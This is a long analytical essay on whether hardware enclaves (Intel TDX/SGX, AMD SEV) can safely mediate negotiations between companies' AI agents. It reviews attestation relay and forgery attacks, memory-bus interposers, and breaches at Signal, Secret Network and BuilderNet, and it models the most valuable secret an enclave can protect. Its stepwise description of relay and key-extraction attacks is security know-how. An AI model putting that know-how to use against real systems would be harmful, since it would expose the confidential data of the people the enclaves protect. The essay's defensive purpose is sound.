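| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | One AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5), with Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | SEV firmware dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |

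The BIOS in the table is the firmware that starts the machine. Once AMD's fixes for Mior reach a server, the seller's agent should be able to require the new firmware, because Mior changes the measurement but not the signing key. A stolen key is harder to guard against, because its holder can write any version number the agent requires.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A genuine attestation report about a sound enclave doesn't protect a client's data if the data goes somewhere else. An ordinary TLS certificate shows a client whose server it has reached. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and a related draft standard, which both send an attestation report in place of that certificate. The client then learns which program is running, but not whose machine is running it.

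This allows a diversion attack. Suppose the two companies hire a mediation firm with a guarded data centre. The manufacturer runs the same program on its own server, fits an interposer, and redirects the seller's connection there. The seller's agent sees the right measurement and a valid signature, and sends the recipe to the manufacturer's server. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for certifying which organisation a machine belongs to, treats diversion as a threat only if the other machine is open to physical attack. That assumes software can't break the enclave, so an attack such as Mior would make diversion a threat even when the other machine is physically secure.

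In a relay attack, the seller's agent receives a report from one machine and encrypts its data for another. The simplest version works when the report contains only the agent's nonce:

1. The seller's agent connects to the attacker's machine and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine mediator, which returns a signed report containing it.
3. The attacker passes the report to the agent. The agent accepts it and sends the recipe over the channel it has just opened with the attacker.

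The signed key exchange in the earlier battery sale blocks this version because the hardware's signature also covers both halves of the encryption key. Many systems instead put the server's public key in the report, so an attacker also needs the matching private key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the attacker could get that key through physical access, transient execution or a side channel.

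In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to check seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection. All seven allowed relays, partly because the server in the systems they examined prepares its report before the key that will encrypt the recipe exists. The server sends the report during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up the connection, but the key depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one.

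The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), and software from Privasys. Cocos AI had no patch when the database entry appeared in March 2026. The consortium archived its prototype in July, and in September Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

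*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, still classed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Meta had by then updated its specification to include the server's public key as well as a nonce, but this was one of the seven methods that failed. Meta revised its technical paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, again in October, so the draft may not describe the system's current design.

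Anjuna, a confidential computing company, objects to headlines that called the technology's core trust mechanism broken. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, it accepts the findings but argues that the researchers broke a protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this view, but it is right about the cause. The distinction matters because software developers can fix a protocol but nobody can change the memory encryption in a chip already in a server. For a seller using an affected system, though, the result would be the same whether the flaw was in the protocol or the hardware.

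Sardar and colleagues also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the flaw they describe has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while Fabricked has 5.9 and TEE.fail has no score. This comparison is less persuasive. TEE.fail has no score because nobody entered it in the database, and a forged report from any computer harms a seller at least as much as a relayed one.

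They recommend requesting the report after the handshake, when both ends have the final encryption key, and tying the report to that key. The seller's agent should also require an ordinary certificate naming the mediation firm. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* points out that a certificate and a report aren't enough if they belong to different machines. Its design, TLSLatch, checks that the server's half of the current encryption key came from inside the enclave, and blocks outgoing data until the check succeeds. The battery seller's software could likewise hold the recipe back until it had verified both the certificate and the report for that connection.

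### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks such as interposers are outside the scope of what their chips protect against. Intel wrote in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research had not changed its position. There is a reasonable case for this position, because encryption with stronger checks would have to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of memory traffic per second, and large data centres have guards, locks and cameras. Even without physical protection, an enclave can keep out a remote hacker or another customer on the same machine.

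De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which controls physical access to the servers. DDRop needs only one brief visit to install the board, and the rest of the attack is done in software. A technician could install it, someone could plant it while the server was in transit, or a government could compel the operator to allow access. Chuang and colleagues similarly point out that server enclaves rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

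Vendors' marketing adds to the confusion. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not display these exclusions prominently. All three also promote enclaves for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. In the same article, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, complained that the features "keep getting broken" while vendors still sell them for such uses.

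Mior and the Milan seed extraction fall outside this dispute. AMD's own threat model treats the BIOS and the hypervisor as untrusted, so both attacks break protections that AMD promises. A mediator on an AMD machine therefore needs current firmware and a recent chip, no matter who hosts it.

Whether a customer can accept the chip makers' exclusion of interposer attacks depends on what the host stands to gain. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider can reasonably accept it, because the provider would gain little from one customer's data and could lose its other customers if anyone found an interposer in its machines.

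The researchers' argument matters more when a party to the negotiation hosts the enclave. If the manufacturer hosts it, the manufacturer can open the case and install whatever it likes before the session, with no time limit. The recipe is worth €10 million to the manufacturer, and the parts for DDRop cost $159. Excluding physical attacks then leaves the seller unprotected against the company it most needs to guard against, so the seller should treat the session much like showing the recipe under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. If the seller hosts the enclave, the manufacturer's price limit is exposed in the same way.

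Using the manufacturer's cloud provider is safer, because the manufacturer usually can't enter the provider's data centre. The seller still has to consider how much the provider depends on the manufacturer's business, and whether a bribed technician could get to the machine. If the two companies belong to the same corporate group, the seller should treat the provider as if it were the manufacturer.

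Even with an independent provider, the manufacturer could still forge a report. Without touching the provider's machines, it could extract a provisioning key from a server in its own laboratory and send the seller's agent the address of a fake mediator, supposedly in the provider's data centre. The forged report would look genuine. To detect the forgery, the seller's agent would also have to verify that the machine that signed the report is in the provider's building, which is the purpose of location proofs.

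## What has happened where enclaves already mediate?

A few services already use enclaves to take private data from parties that don't trust one another and return a limited result. The messaging app Signal matches address books this way, Secret Network runs blockchain programs on encrypted data, and BuilderNet combines trading orders from competing firms. None handles anything like a battery recipe, but they have run long enough for researchers to attack them and their operators to respond.

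### Matching address books at Signal

When someone installs Signal, the app needs to find out which of their contacts also use it. Sending the phone numbers to Signal's servers would show Signal who knows whom. The app used to send a hash of each number instead, but Signal's *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017) explains that this gave little protection because there are so few possible phone numbers. A ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values, so anyone can hash them all and look for matches. So users had to trust that Signal was running its published code, which didn't store the lists.

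In 2017, Signal moved contact matching into an SGX enclave. The user's phone checks the attestation report against the published program, which anyone can compile to get the same measurement. The phone then encrypts the contact list and sends it to the enclave, which returns an encrypted list of the contacts who use Signal. This should keep the contacts hidden from Signal, and the user learns nothing else about Signal's table of users.

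The host could still watch which parts of memory the enclave used. Signal's servers supplied the user table, so they could work out where each number was stored and see which ones the enclave looked up. SGX also offered only 128 megabytes of encrypted memory at the time, too little for the table, which had to stay outside the enclave. The 2017 design therefore read the whole table every time:

1. The enclave collects requests from many users and puts the submitted numbers into a small table of its own. It writes to every part of this table equally often, so the host can't see where each number went.
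2. It goes through all registered users in order and checks whether each one's number is in the small table.
3. It writes a result every time, whether or not there is a match.
4. It sends each user an encrypted answer.

Matching contacts became expensive as Signal grew. Whittaker and Lund (2023), in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, report that at the peak, nearly 600 servers were used only for this, at a cost of more than $2 million a year.

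Signal then switched to oblivious RAM, which keeps moving data so that the host can't tell which entry the enclave has read. gconnell (2022), in *Technology Deep Dive*, estimates that finding one number among a billion users takes about 30 steps, each with 30 reads and 30 writes, or 1,800 memory accesses. A full scan takes a billion reads, but one scan served a whole batch of requests, so the saving per request was smaller than those figures suggest. If a batch contained 10,000 numbers, the scan would take 100,000 reads per number, about 56 times as many accesses as oblivious RAM. By November 2023, better algorithms and newer hardware let Signal handle more traffic than ever with only around 10 servers. A mediator that hides its tokenizer's lookups could benefit from similar progress.

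Signal's enclave code hides its memory accesses, but CyberInsider reports that a researcher at V12 found two serious flaws elsewhere in the code. The program splits the user database into parts and is meant to have one worker handle each part, but it didn't stop the host from starting a second worker. By timing the two workers carefully, a host could read any of the enclave's memory. The other flaw let a host run its own code inside the enclave by replacing a piece of data after the enclave had checked it but before the enclave used it.

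V12 exploited both flaws on hardware matching Signal's live service and extracted the private key that protects users' connections. A host with this key could impersonate the enclave and decrypt contact lists. Signal has fixed both flaws, but attestation would not have revealed them, because the enclave was running the genuine program. The code was public and only compared phone numbers. A mediator that reads documents, runs a language model and enforces a release rule needs far more code, which leaves more room for such mistakes.

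### Why Signal still needs rate limits

An enclave doesn't stop a user from asking too many questions. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues studied WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* and found that large-scale crawling was still possible. A crawler submits phone numbers in bulk to find out which ones belong to users. Every answer is correct and permitted, as in the manufacturer's search for the seller's reserve price.

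If each account could check 10,000 new numbers a day, a thousand accounts would need nearly three years to check all 10 billion ten-digit numbers. Without a limit, only server speed would slow a crawler down, and Signal has worked hard to make its servers faster.

Signal's staff can't read the queries, so they can't recognise a crawler by the numbers it asks about. They have to limit how many numbers each account submits, and this works only if accounts are hard to get in bulk. Signal verifies a phone number for every new account, which costs it about $6 million a year in fees but helps keep out fake accounts.

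### One key for a whole blockchain

On an ordinary blockchain, many computers, or nodes, repeat each calculation, so the data have to be public. Secret Network encrypts the data and has the nodes do the calculations inside SGX enclaves. Every node must be able to read the same data, so the designers put the same private key in every enclave. The enclaves derive this key from a secret called the consensus seed, and users encrypt their messages with the matching public key. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (sgx.fail), a website by the researchers who attacked the network, describes Secret Network as the first publicly available enclave-based system for private smart contracts.

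In 2022, the researchers extracted the seed using ÆPIC Leak, the flaw that exposed stale data in Intel processors. They bought a vulnerable PC and set it up as a node by following the project's public instructions. The PC passed attestation because Intel was still giving operators time to install the fix. Its enclave then received the seed and saved an encrypted copy to disk, and the researchers read the seed when the enclave decrypted that copy. Andrew Miller, who led the work, told The Block that they "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network" (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

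The researchers only had to break into a computer they owned. With a shared key, one compromised node is enough to expose everything. If each of 100 nodes independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real risk was higher because an attacker could add a vulnerable machine instead of hoping to find one. Phala, a rival network, similarly wrote that the secrecy of the whole network depended on its least secure nodes.

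Someone with the seed could also decrypt every private transaction since the chain began, because a blockchain keeps its encrypted messages permanently and lets anyone copy them. The attack didn't let anyone change the record of who owned what, so users' funds were generally safe.

### What replacing the key could and couldn't repair

Intel's flaw became public on August 9, 2022. Secret Network's developers blocked new nodes on October 4, shortly after the researchers contacted them. During those eight weeks, anyone could have joined with a vulnerable PC and saved an encrypted copy of the seed. They could have extracted the seed later without reconnecting to the network, so blocking new nodes didn't remove this risk.

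Secret Network (2022) estimated that less than 5% of its nodes had been vulnerable. Only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and the developers traced nearly all the others to known participants. An upgrade in November ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets. The developers said they were confident that no data had leaked.

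The researchers replied that nobody could be certain. An attacker who already had a sound node could have used it to give the seed to a vulnerable machine offline, leaving no record on the blockchain. The developers considered this possible in theory but implausible. The researchers have the better argument, because the records show only who joined openly and so can't rule out that someone copied the seed.

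The developers also began work on seed rotation, which lets the network replace its seed and protect later data with the new one. This limits the damage from a theft, but it can't make old messages secret again, because a project can't delete every copy of its blockchain.

Secret Network also restricted new nodes to server hardware, which it considered less exposed than PCs. Most of its nodes were already servers. But in 2025, the WireTap attack exploited the weaker memory encryption that Intel uses on servers. The researchers forged an enclave on Secret Network's test system and read confidential data there. According to SecurityWeek, they extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes and also obtained keys to contract data on Phala. Phala was exposed even though it had avoided Secret Network's particular mistake and had argued in 2022 that its design would protect it from SGX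 flaws.

In response to WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, drew up a list of trusted ones and replaced the seed. It planned to admit machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically and to let participants vote on others. When TEE.fail appeared a few weeks later, Secret Network's *Secret Labs Response to TEE.fail DDR5 Vulnerability* told users and node operators they didn't need to do anything further.

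That was too reassuring, because Chuang and colleagues had shown that an attacker with an interposer could extract a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave and use it to get the master key, without forging an attestation report. A list of trusted nodes keeps strangers out, but an operator on the list can still attack its own machine. As long as all the nodes share a key, one dishonest operator can extract it. Users therefore have to trust the operators, which the enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

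A mediation firm with a hundred machines might also want them to share a key, so that any machine could take over a session if another failed. But someone who compromised one machine could then read every recipe the firm had stored or received under that key. If each session has its own key, kept on one machine and deleted when the session ends, the attacker gets only the sales that machine is handling. The drawback is that a crash can end a negotiation and may force the two companies to start again.

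### Combining orders from competing traders

Of these services, BuilderNet is the closest to a commercial mediator. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and specialists called block builders usually choose and order the transactions in each block. Someone who sees a large purchase before it goes through can buy first and sell at a higher price, which is called front-running. Traders therefore want to hide their orders from the builder, but the builder needs those orders to assemble the block.

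Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, launched BuilderNet with two other companies, Beaverbuild and Nethermind. At the time, according to BuilderNet, two builders produced 90% of Ethereum's blocks, helped by exclusive deals for traders' orders. BuilderNet lets several operators use the same orders without being able to read them:

1. Each operator runs the same open-source program in a TDX virtual machine.
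2. The program creates an encryption key that exists only inside that machine. A trader checks the attestation report and sends an encrypted order.
3. The machines share the orders with one another, and each puts together a block.
4. If one of their blocks wins a place on the blockchain, the program pays refunds to the traders whose orders made it more valuable.

To work out a refund, the program calculates how much the best possible block would have earned without the trader's order. If a block earns 1 ether with the order and 0.9 without it, the order added 0.1 ether. *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, mentions that BuilderNet archives the orders to make this calculation. A battery mediator that has to delete the recipe after failed talks couldn't keep such an archive, so it would have to settle all payments before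 the session ended.

Chuang and colleagues used a forged attestation to attack BuilderNet in 2025. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and front-run traders without being detected. Flashbots replied that the attack didn't apply to the live system. The researchers had attacked an instance in their own laboratory. Operators of the live system need permission to join and must use approved cloud providers, where they can't attach an interposer. BuilderNet also accepts connections only from listed internet addresses, so a forged attestation isn't enough to connect.

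Both accounts can be true. The attack defeated attestation, but the live system was safe because it didn't rely on attestation alone. With attestation defeated, its safety depended on Flashbots' choice of operators and on a cloud company's physical security. Flashbots wants to let anyone join eventually, and it accepts that this will require stronger protection. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, are developing a way for a machine to prove that it is in an approved data centre.

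Forged attestation has also worked against a live service with no such extra checks. PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, uses an SGX enclave to keep the discs' decryption keys from the computer's owner. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted attestations from outdated machines. According to sgx.fail, researchers used Foreshadow to steal the attestation keys from one such machine, ran the company's code outside any enclave, and received the disc keys from CyberLink's server.

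BuilderNet's approved clouds are not always up to date either. In December 2025, BuilderNet's release notes (2025) still listed an image for Azure, where Microsoft's staff control the physical machines. BuilderNet's *Engineering Sync Readout* (2025) noted that about one in six of the TDX machines Azure supplied had an outdated version of the software that loads Intel's TDX module. The engineers tested a change that let their verification software override the patch level.

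Intel also continues to find flaws. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) lists four new disclosures that concern TDX. Two involved Intel software that Flashbots doesn't use. The other two affected the TDX module and the processor's microcode. Flashbots said these didn't put BuilderNet at risk because no untrusted person had privileged access to the system, but it still planned to patch the machines.

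Most of BuilderNet's secrets soon lose their value, which gives it an advantage over Secret Network. Everyone can read an order once it appears in a published block, so an attacker who recorded encrypted orders today and decrypted them next year would gain little. A front-runner has to break the system before the trade happens. The battery seller's recipe is more like Secret Network's data, because a rival could still profit from it years later.

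### Agents in enclaves

Two prototypes each cover part of an agent negotiation. Duddu and He's prototype ran a neutral model in an enclave but didn't bargain over a price, and the one by Breckenridge and colleagues only checked evidence. Bottazzi and Park's seller agents faced a buyer, but without an enclave. These experiments don't show how two companies' agents would behave with a real secret and real money at stake.

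*Rise of AI Agents*, another post on Flashbots' forum, mostly discusses uses that involve a single principal. For example, an agent that posts on someone's social media account needs the account's keys or login cookie, and could misuse either. The post mentions OAuth 3.0, a proposal for letting people delegate limited access to their accounts. Single-principal uses are simpler than mediation because the agent has only one person's secrets and instructions.

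Developers can already put such agents into enclaves with dstack, software from Phala that moves existing programs into TDX machines with few changes. Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX reports to break the guarantees of two applications built on dstack, one for running data-analysis notebooks and one that provides an interface to a language model.

When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of its use outside research. The failures in the table also come from researchers' demonstrations. But a thief who copied a key from an enclave would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

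| Service | Secret held | How long the secret matters | Who hosts the machine | Known failure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Users' address books | Possibly years, though the enclave needs them only for one query | A cloud provider (Azure), for Signal | Two bugs that let a malicious host extract the enclave's private key | Signal fixed the code, but this can't protect a list that a host has already copied |
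| Secret Network | One seed that unlocks all private contract data | As long as anyone keeps a copy of the blockchain | Independent node operators, restricted to a trusted list since 2025 | Researchers extracted the seed in 2022, and an interposer attack in 2025 gave access to the master key | A new seed protects later data but not earlier data |
| BuilderNet | Traders' pending orders and configuration secrets | Usually seconds for orders that enter a block, longer for configuration secrets | Approved cloud providers, for permitted operators | Forged attestation against a laboratory instance | Flashbots made no change, but after a real theft it would need to replace the secrets and exclude the operator |

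## How valuable a secret can an enclave mediator protect?

Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves, but a thief who copies their methods still needs skill, time and access to a machine. Someone might make that effort to steal a recipe worth €10 million but not a reserve price worth €20,000. Stephenson and colleagues work out how valuable a secret has to be for stealing it to be profitable.

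### When stealing doesn't pay

In their model, the seller splits a secret worth ω among enclaves run by several providers, and any k of those providers can reconstruct it by colluding. The colluders share the proceeds equally. Each provider's breach has a chance p of coming to light. If any of the breaches does, every colluder pays a penalty C and gets nothing. The chance of this is P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Stealing doesn't pay when each colluder's expected gain is no larger than its expected penalty:

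(1 − P) × ω/k ≤ P × C

Solving for ω gives the value of the most valuable secret that the arrangement protects, Φ:

Φ = k × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C / (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows this limit for a penalty of €10 million.

| Chance that one breach comes to light | One provider has the secret (k = 1) | Three providers must collude (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1.1 million | €11.2 million |
| 1% | €101,000 | €0.9 million |
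| 0.1% | €10,000 | €90,000 |

With three providers, a recipe worth €10 million is just within the limit if p is 10% but far above it if p is 1%. When p is small, Φ is roughly k² × p × C, because a larger group is more likely to get caught and each member gets a smaller share.

The paper's main text prints the inequality with pᵏ in place of P. But pᵏ is the chance that all k breaches come to light, so under that version a larger conspiracy would be safer for its members. With three providers and p at 10%, the limit would be only about €30,000. Appendix D uses P and assumes that larger conspiracies are easier to notice. This matches the formula for Φ, so the pᵏ version is almost certainly a mistake.

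The appendix also considers conspiracies that attract extra attention, by replacing the exponent k with k^γ. In its example, γ is 2, p is 0.5% and three of five providers collude. The three have a 4.4% chance of getting caught, and the limit is 0.138 × C. Stephenson and colleagues estimate C by assuming that a provider caught stealing loses its whole enclave business. They also assume a future market of $15 billion a year, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, which gives a present value of $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each of the five providers. These assumptions, which they call "somewhat ad hoc", put the limit at about $1.03 billion. Without the extra attention (γ = 1), the limit would be about $340 million.

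The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that thieves who get caught gain nothing, but they may still be able to use the stolen recipe. If they can, the limit for three providers at 10% falls from €11.2 million to €8.1 million. The formula also covers only one secret, while a provider that breaks into a machine may get many and pay the penalty once. If one key unlocks a hundred recipes worth €100,000 each, stealing it is as tempting as stealing a single €10 million recipe.

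For a secret worth more than the limit, Stephenson and colleagues suggest revealing only a part worth Φ. If the limit were €0.9 million, the battery seller would gain about €0.28 million over working alone, compared with €3 million if it revealed everything. This also assumes that the manufacturer's agent can value part of a recipe separately, but half a recipe may reveal little about whether the battery works.

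### Who would notice a breach?

Nobody has measured p. Stephenson and colleagues expect a breach to leave traces, such as altered microcode or entries in the machine's logs. But in the DDRop attack, which blocks writes to memory, the victim's mediator keeps running and its attestation status doesn't change. De Meulemeester and colleagues say earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The companies therefore can't rely on the mediator's software to detect an attack.

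People might notice an attack instead. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. It argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to hide, because someone has to bring in the equipment, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data. The seller could also discover a theft years later, when a rival starts selling a very similar battery, but would then have to show that the rival got the recipe from the enclave and not from its own research or a former employee.

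A government may be able to avoid detection. The same post mentions US national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post argues that a cloud provider under such an order could be forced to capture data as it enters and leaves an enclave. The provider would face no penalty for complying, and the customer would never find out. In the formula, p and C would both be close to zero, and so would the limit.

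### Splitting the secret among vendors

The higher limits in the table depend on splitting the secret, and Signal has shown that this works for storage. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes how a user who has lost a phone can recover an encryption key with a PIN. The system divides the key's protection among Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP machines in Google's cloud, and Nitro enclaves in Amazon's cloud. An attacker has to break all three before the user's app replaces the key, which Connell and colleagues consider unlikely because vendors patch many flaws quickly. Recovery takes about a third of a second, and the servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, but nobody can recover a key while any of the three is down.

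The battery companies could store the recipe this way during a negotiation lasting several weeks. They would encrypt it and split the key into three shares, all of which are needed to decrypt it. If each machine had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing all three shares would be one in a million. The real chance is higher because the breaches may not be independent. DDRop, for example, works against both Intel and AMD servers, although a thief would still need access to several companies' buildings.

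Signal's servers never have to assemble the key, because the user's device does that. A mediator's model, however, can't judge a recipe from three meaningless shares. One machine has to combine them and give the model the full text, so anyone who has compromised that machine can get the whole recipe. During the session, the chance of losing the recipe is therefore 1% again, and the limit is the same as for a single provider. With p at 10%, the limit falls from €11.2 million to €1.1 million.

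The companies could avoid this by also splitting the computation among the vendors' enclaves, using secure multi-party computation. The session could then take days, and they would probably have to use a less capable model.

If the companies instead ran the same session in three clouds and compared the answers, they could detect a host that had tampered with one of them. But each extra copy would make the secret easier to steal, as with Secret Network's shared key.

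### Proving where the machine is

The limit for a single provider assumes that a company with something to lose runs the machine. Without a location check, the machine could be a fake mediator in the manufacturer's own laboratory, where nobody would report a breach. Proof of Cloud refers generally to methods that tie an attestation report to a known company's data centre.

Google's method is available now. Every Intel server that supports TDX has a unique identifier, which appears in the certificate behind its attestation reports. Following Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the seller's agent would check the mediator like this:

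1. It requests a report containing a fresh nonce and checks Intel's signatures as usual.
2. It looks up the server's identifier in Google's public registry. The entry shows the server's location and when Google last renewed its attestation certificates.
3. It checks a field in the report that contains a hash of the virtual machine's project, zone and number. This confirms that the report comes from the mediator and not from another customer's machine at Google.

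If the manufacturer steals the attestation key from its own server, it can still sign false reports, but the certificate for that key contains an identifier that isn't in Google's registry. Flashbots has already added a check against this registry to its verification software, although it would prefer a method that any provider could adopt.

Intel is developing Platform Ownership Endorsements, which are signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The seller's agent checks that the statement and the attestation report identify the same machine, and it has to decide whether to trust the statement's signer. The format has no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind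 the Gap*, point out that a dishonest operator could remove a machine from the data centre and keep producing valid proofs. The seller could reduce this risk by accepting only recent statements.

Neither method shows which hypervisor the host is running, so the host could use a modified one to spy through side channels. Rezabek and colleagues address this with a TPM, a separate security chip that records the software a server starts with. A signing key works only if that software matches an approved version, and the enclave's report includes a hash of the key. This ties the enclave, the host's software and the provider's certificate to one machine. They built their design for Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. AMD's attestation doesn't yet record enough about the running system for the design to work on AMD servers.

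A group of blockchain companies relies on human witnesses to confirm which provider has a machine. According to zkVerify (2025), their first ceremony covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Five machines could be enough for a small mediation service, but checking every machine in a large cloud in person would be slow.

All these methods depend on an honest provider. Rezabek and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack, much as Stephenson and colleagues justify their limit. The seller therefore has to trust a cloud company. The enclave still reduces how much trust the seller needs, because a remote administrator would have to find a flaw in the enclave. But a technician with an interposer can use a weakness that nobody plans to fix.

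### What the other defences add

If getting caught would cost a large, neutral host the $7.5 billion that Stephenson and colleagues estimate, even a 0.2% chance of discovery would make stealing a $15 million secret unprofitable. But the host's technicians don't face that penalty. If getting caught would cost a technician €2 million in lost earnings and fines, a €1 million bribe would be worth taking unless the chance of discovery was at least one in three. Companies using the mediator should therefore ask who can open the server and who watches those people, as well as how large the host is.

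Legal liability raises C, and damages could partly compensate the seller. But a larger penalty helps little if breaches are rarely discovered. With p at 0.1%, doubling the penalty from €10 million to €20 million would raise the limit for one machine only from €10,000 to €20,000. A small mediation firm also can't pay more than it owns, so the companies might ask it to carry insurance.

If each session had its own key, a stolen key would unlock only one of the hundred recipes, each worth €100,000. But session keys don't protect a recipe from a thief who is already watching the machine when the session begins.

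Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against known software attacks but doesn't stop attacks that use memory bus interposers. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no fix for them. The seller's agent should check the firmware version on the day of the session, and postpone if researchers have just published a flaw that the chip maker hasn't fixed.

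The companies can also put less into the enclave. They can use a garbled circuit to compare their price limits outside it. The seller might also be able to leave out part of the recipe, such as the exact heating schedule. If that part accounted for €6 million of the recipe's value, a thief would get at most €4 million worth. But the model may need the schedule to judge whether the recipe suits the factory. The manufacturer would also be buying something its agent hadn't inspected, so it might want to withhold some of the payment until it had tried the complete recipe.

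### Which secrets to entrust to an enclave

The limit shows only whether theft would be profitable. The seller also has to weigh the risk of a leak against its possible gain from the session. With perfect agents, the battery seller would earn €7 million from a deal and €4 million alone. If a leak left it with nothing, a session certain to end in a deal would be worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a leak was below 43%. If only one session in five ended in a deal, the chance of a leak would have to be below 13%. A start-up whose only asset is the recipe should accept much less risk than that.

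| | Reserve price for a €200,000 order | Battery recipe | State secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's likely gain | About €20,000 | Up to €10 million | Hard to express in money |
| How long it matters | One afternoon | Years | Possibly decades |
| Likely thief | The other party | The manufacturer, a rival or a bribed technician | Another government |
| Suitable for a commercial enclave? | Yes, with a neutral host and a location check | Only with all the practical defences, and with some remaining risk | No |

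The reserve price is well suited to an enclave mediator because a thief has to get into the right server before the negotiation and gains little by recording the session to decrypt later. The possible gain of €20,000 is below the €101,000 limit for one machine with p at 1% and a penalty of €10 million. The supplier should still check the machine's location, because a dishonest buyer could set up one fake mediator and use it for hundreds of orders.

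The battery recipe is worth about a hundred times that limit, so the seller needs a host that has far more than €10 million to lose and controls its technicians well. The seller should also insist on a location check, a recent chip with current firmware, separate session keys and deletion after failed talks. With these safeguards, the remaining risk may be worth taking if patents and non-disclosure agreements offer little protection. If the manufacturer hosts the enclave, the seller should refuse, because the chance of a leak could be close to 100%.

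The threat of a penalty does little to protect a state secret, because another government may be willing to pay almost any price for it and can compel companies within its reach. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their chips and could have to hand them over, though it calls this speculative. Splitting the secret across Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as Signal does, wouldn't be enough, since all three are American companies. Two governments that wanted a mediator would need hardware that both had inspected, kept in a room that both guarded.
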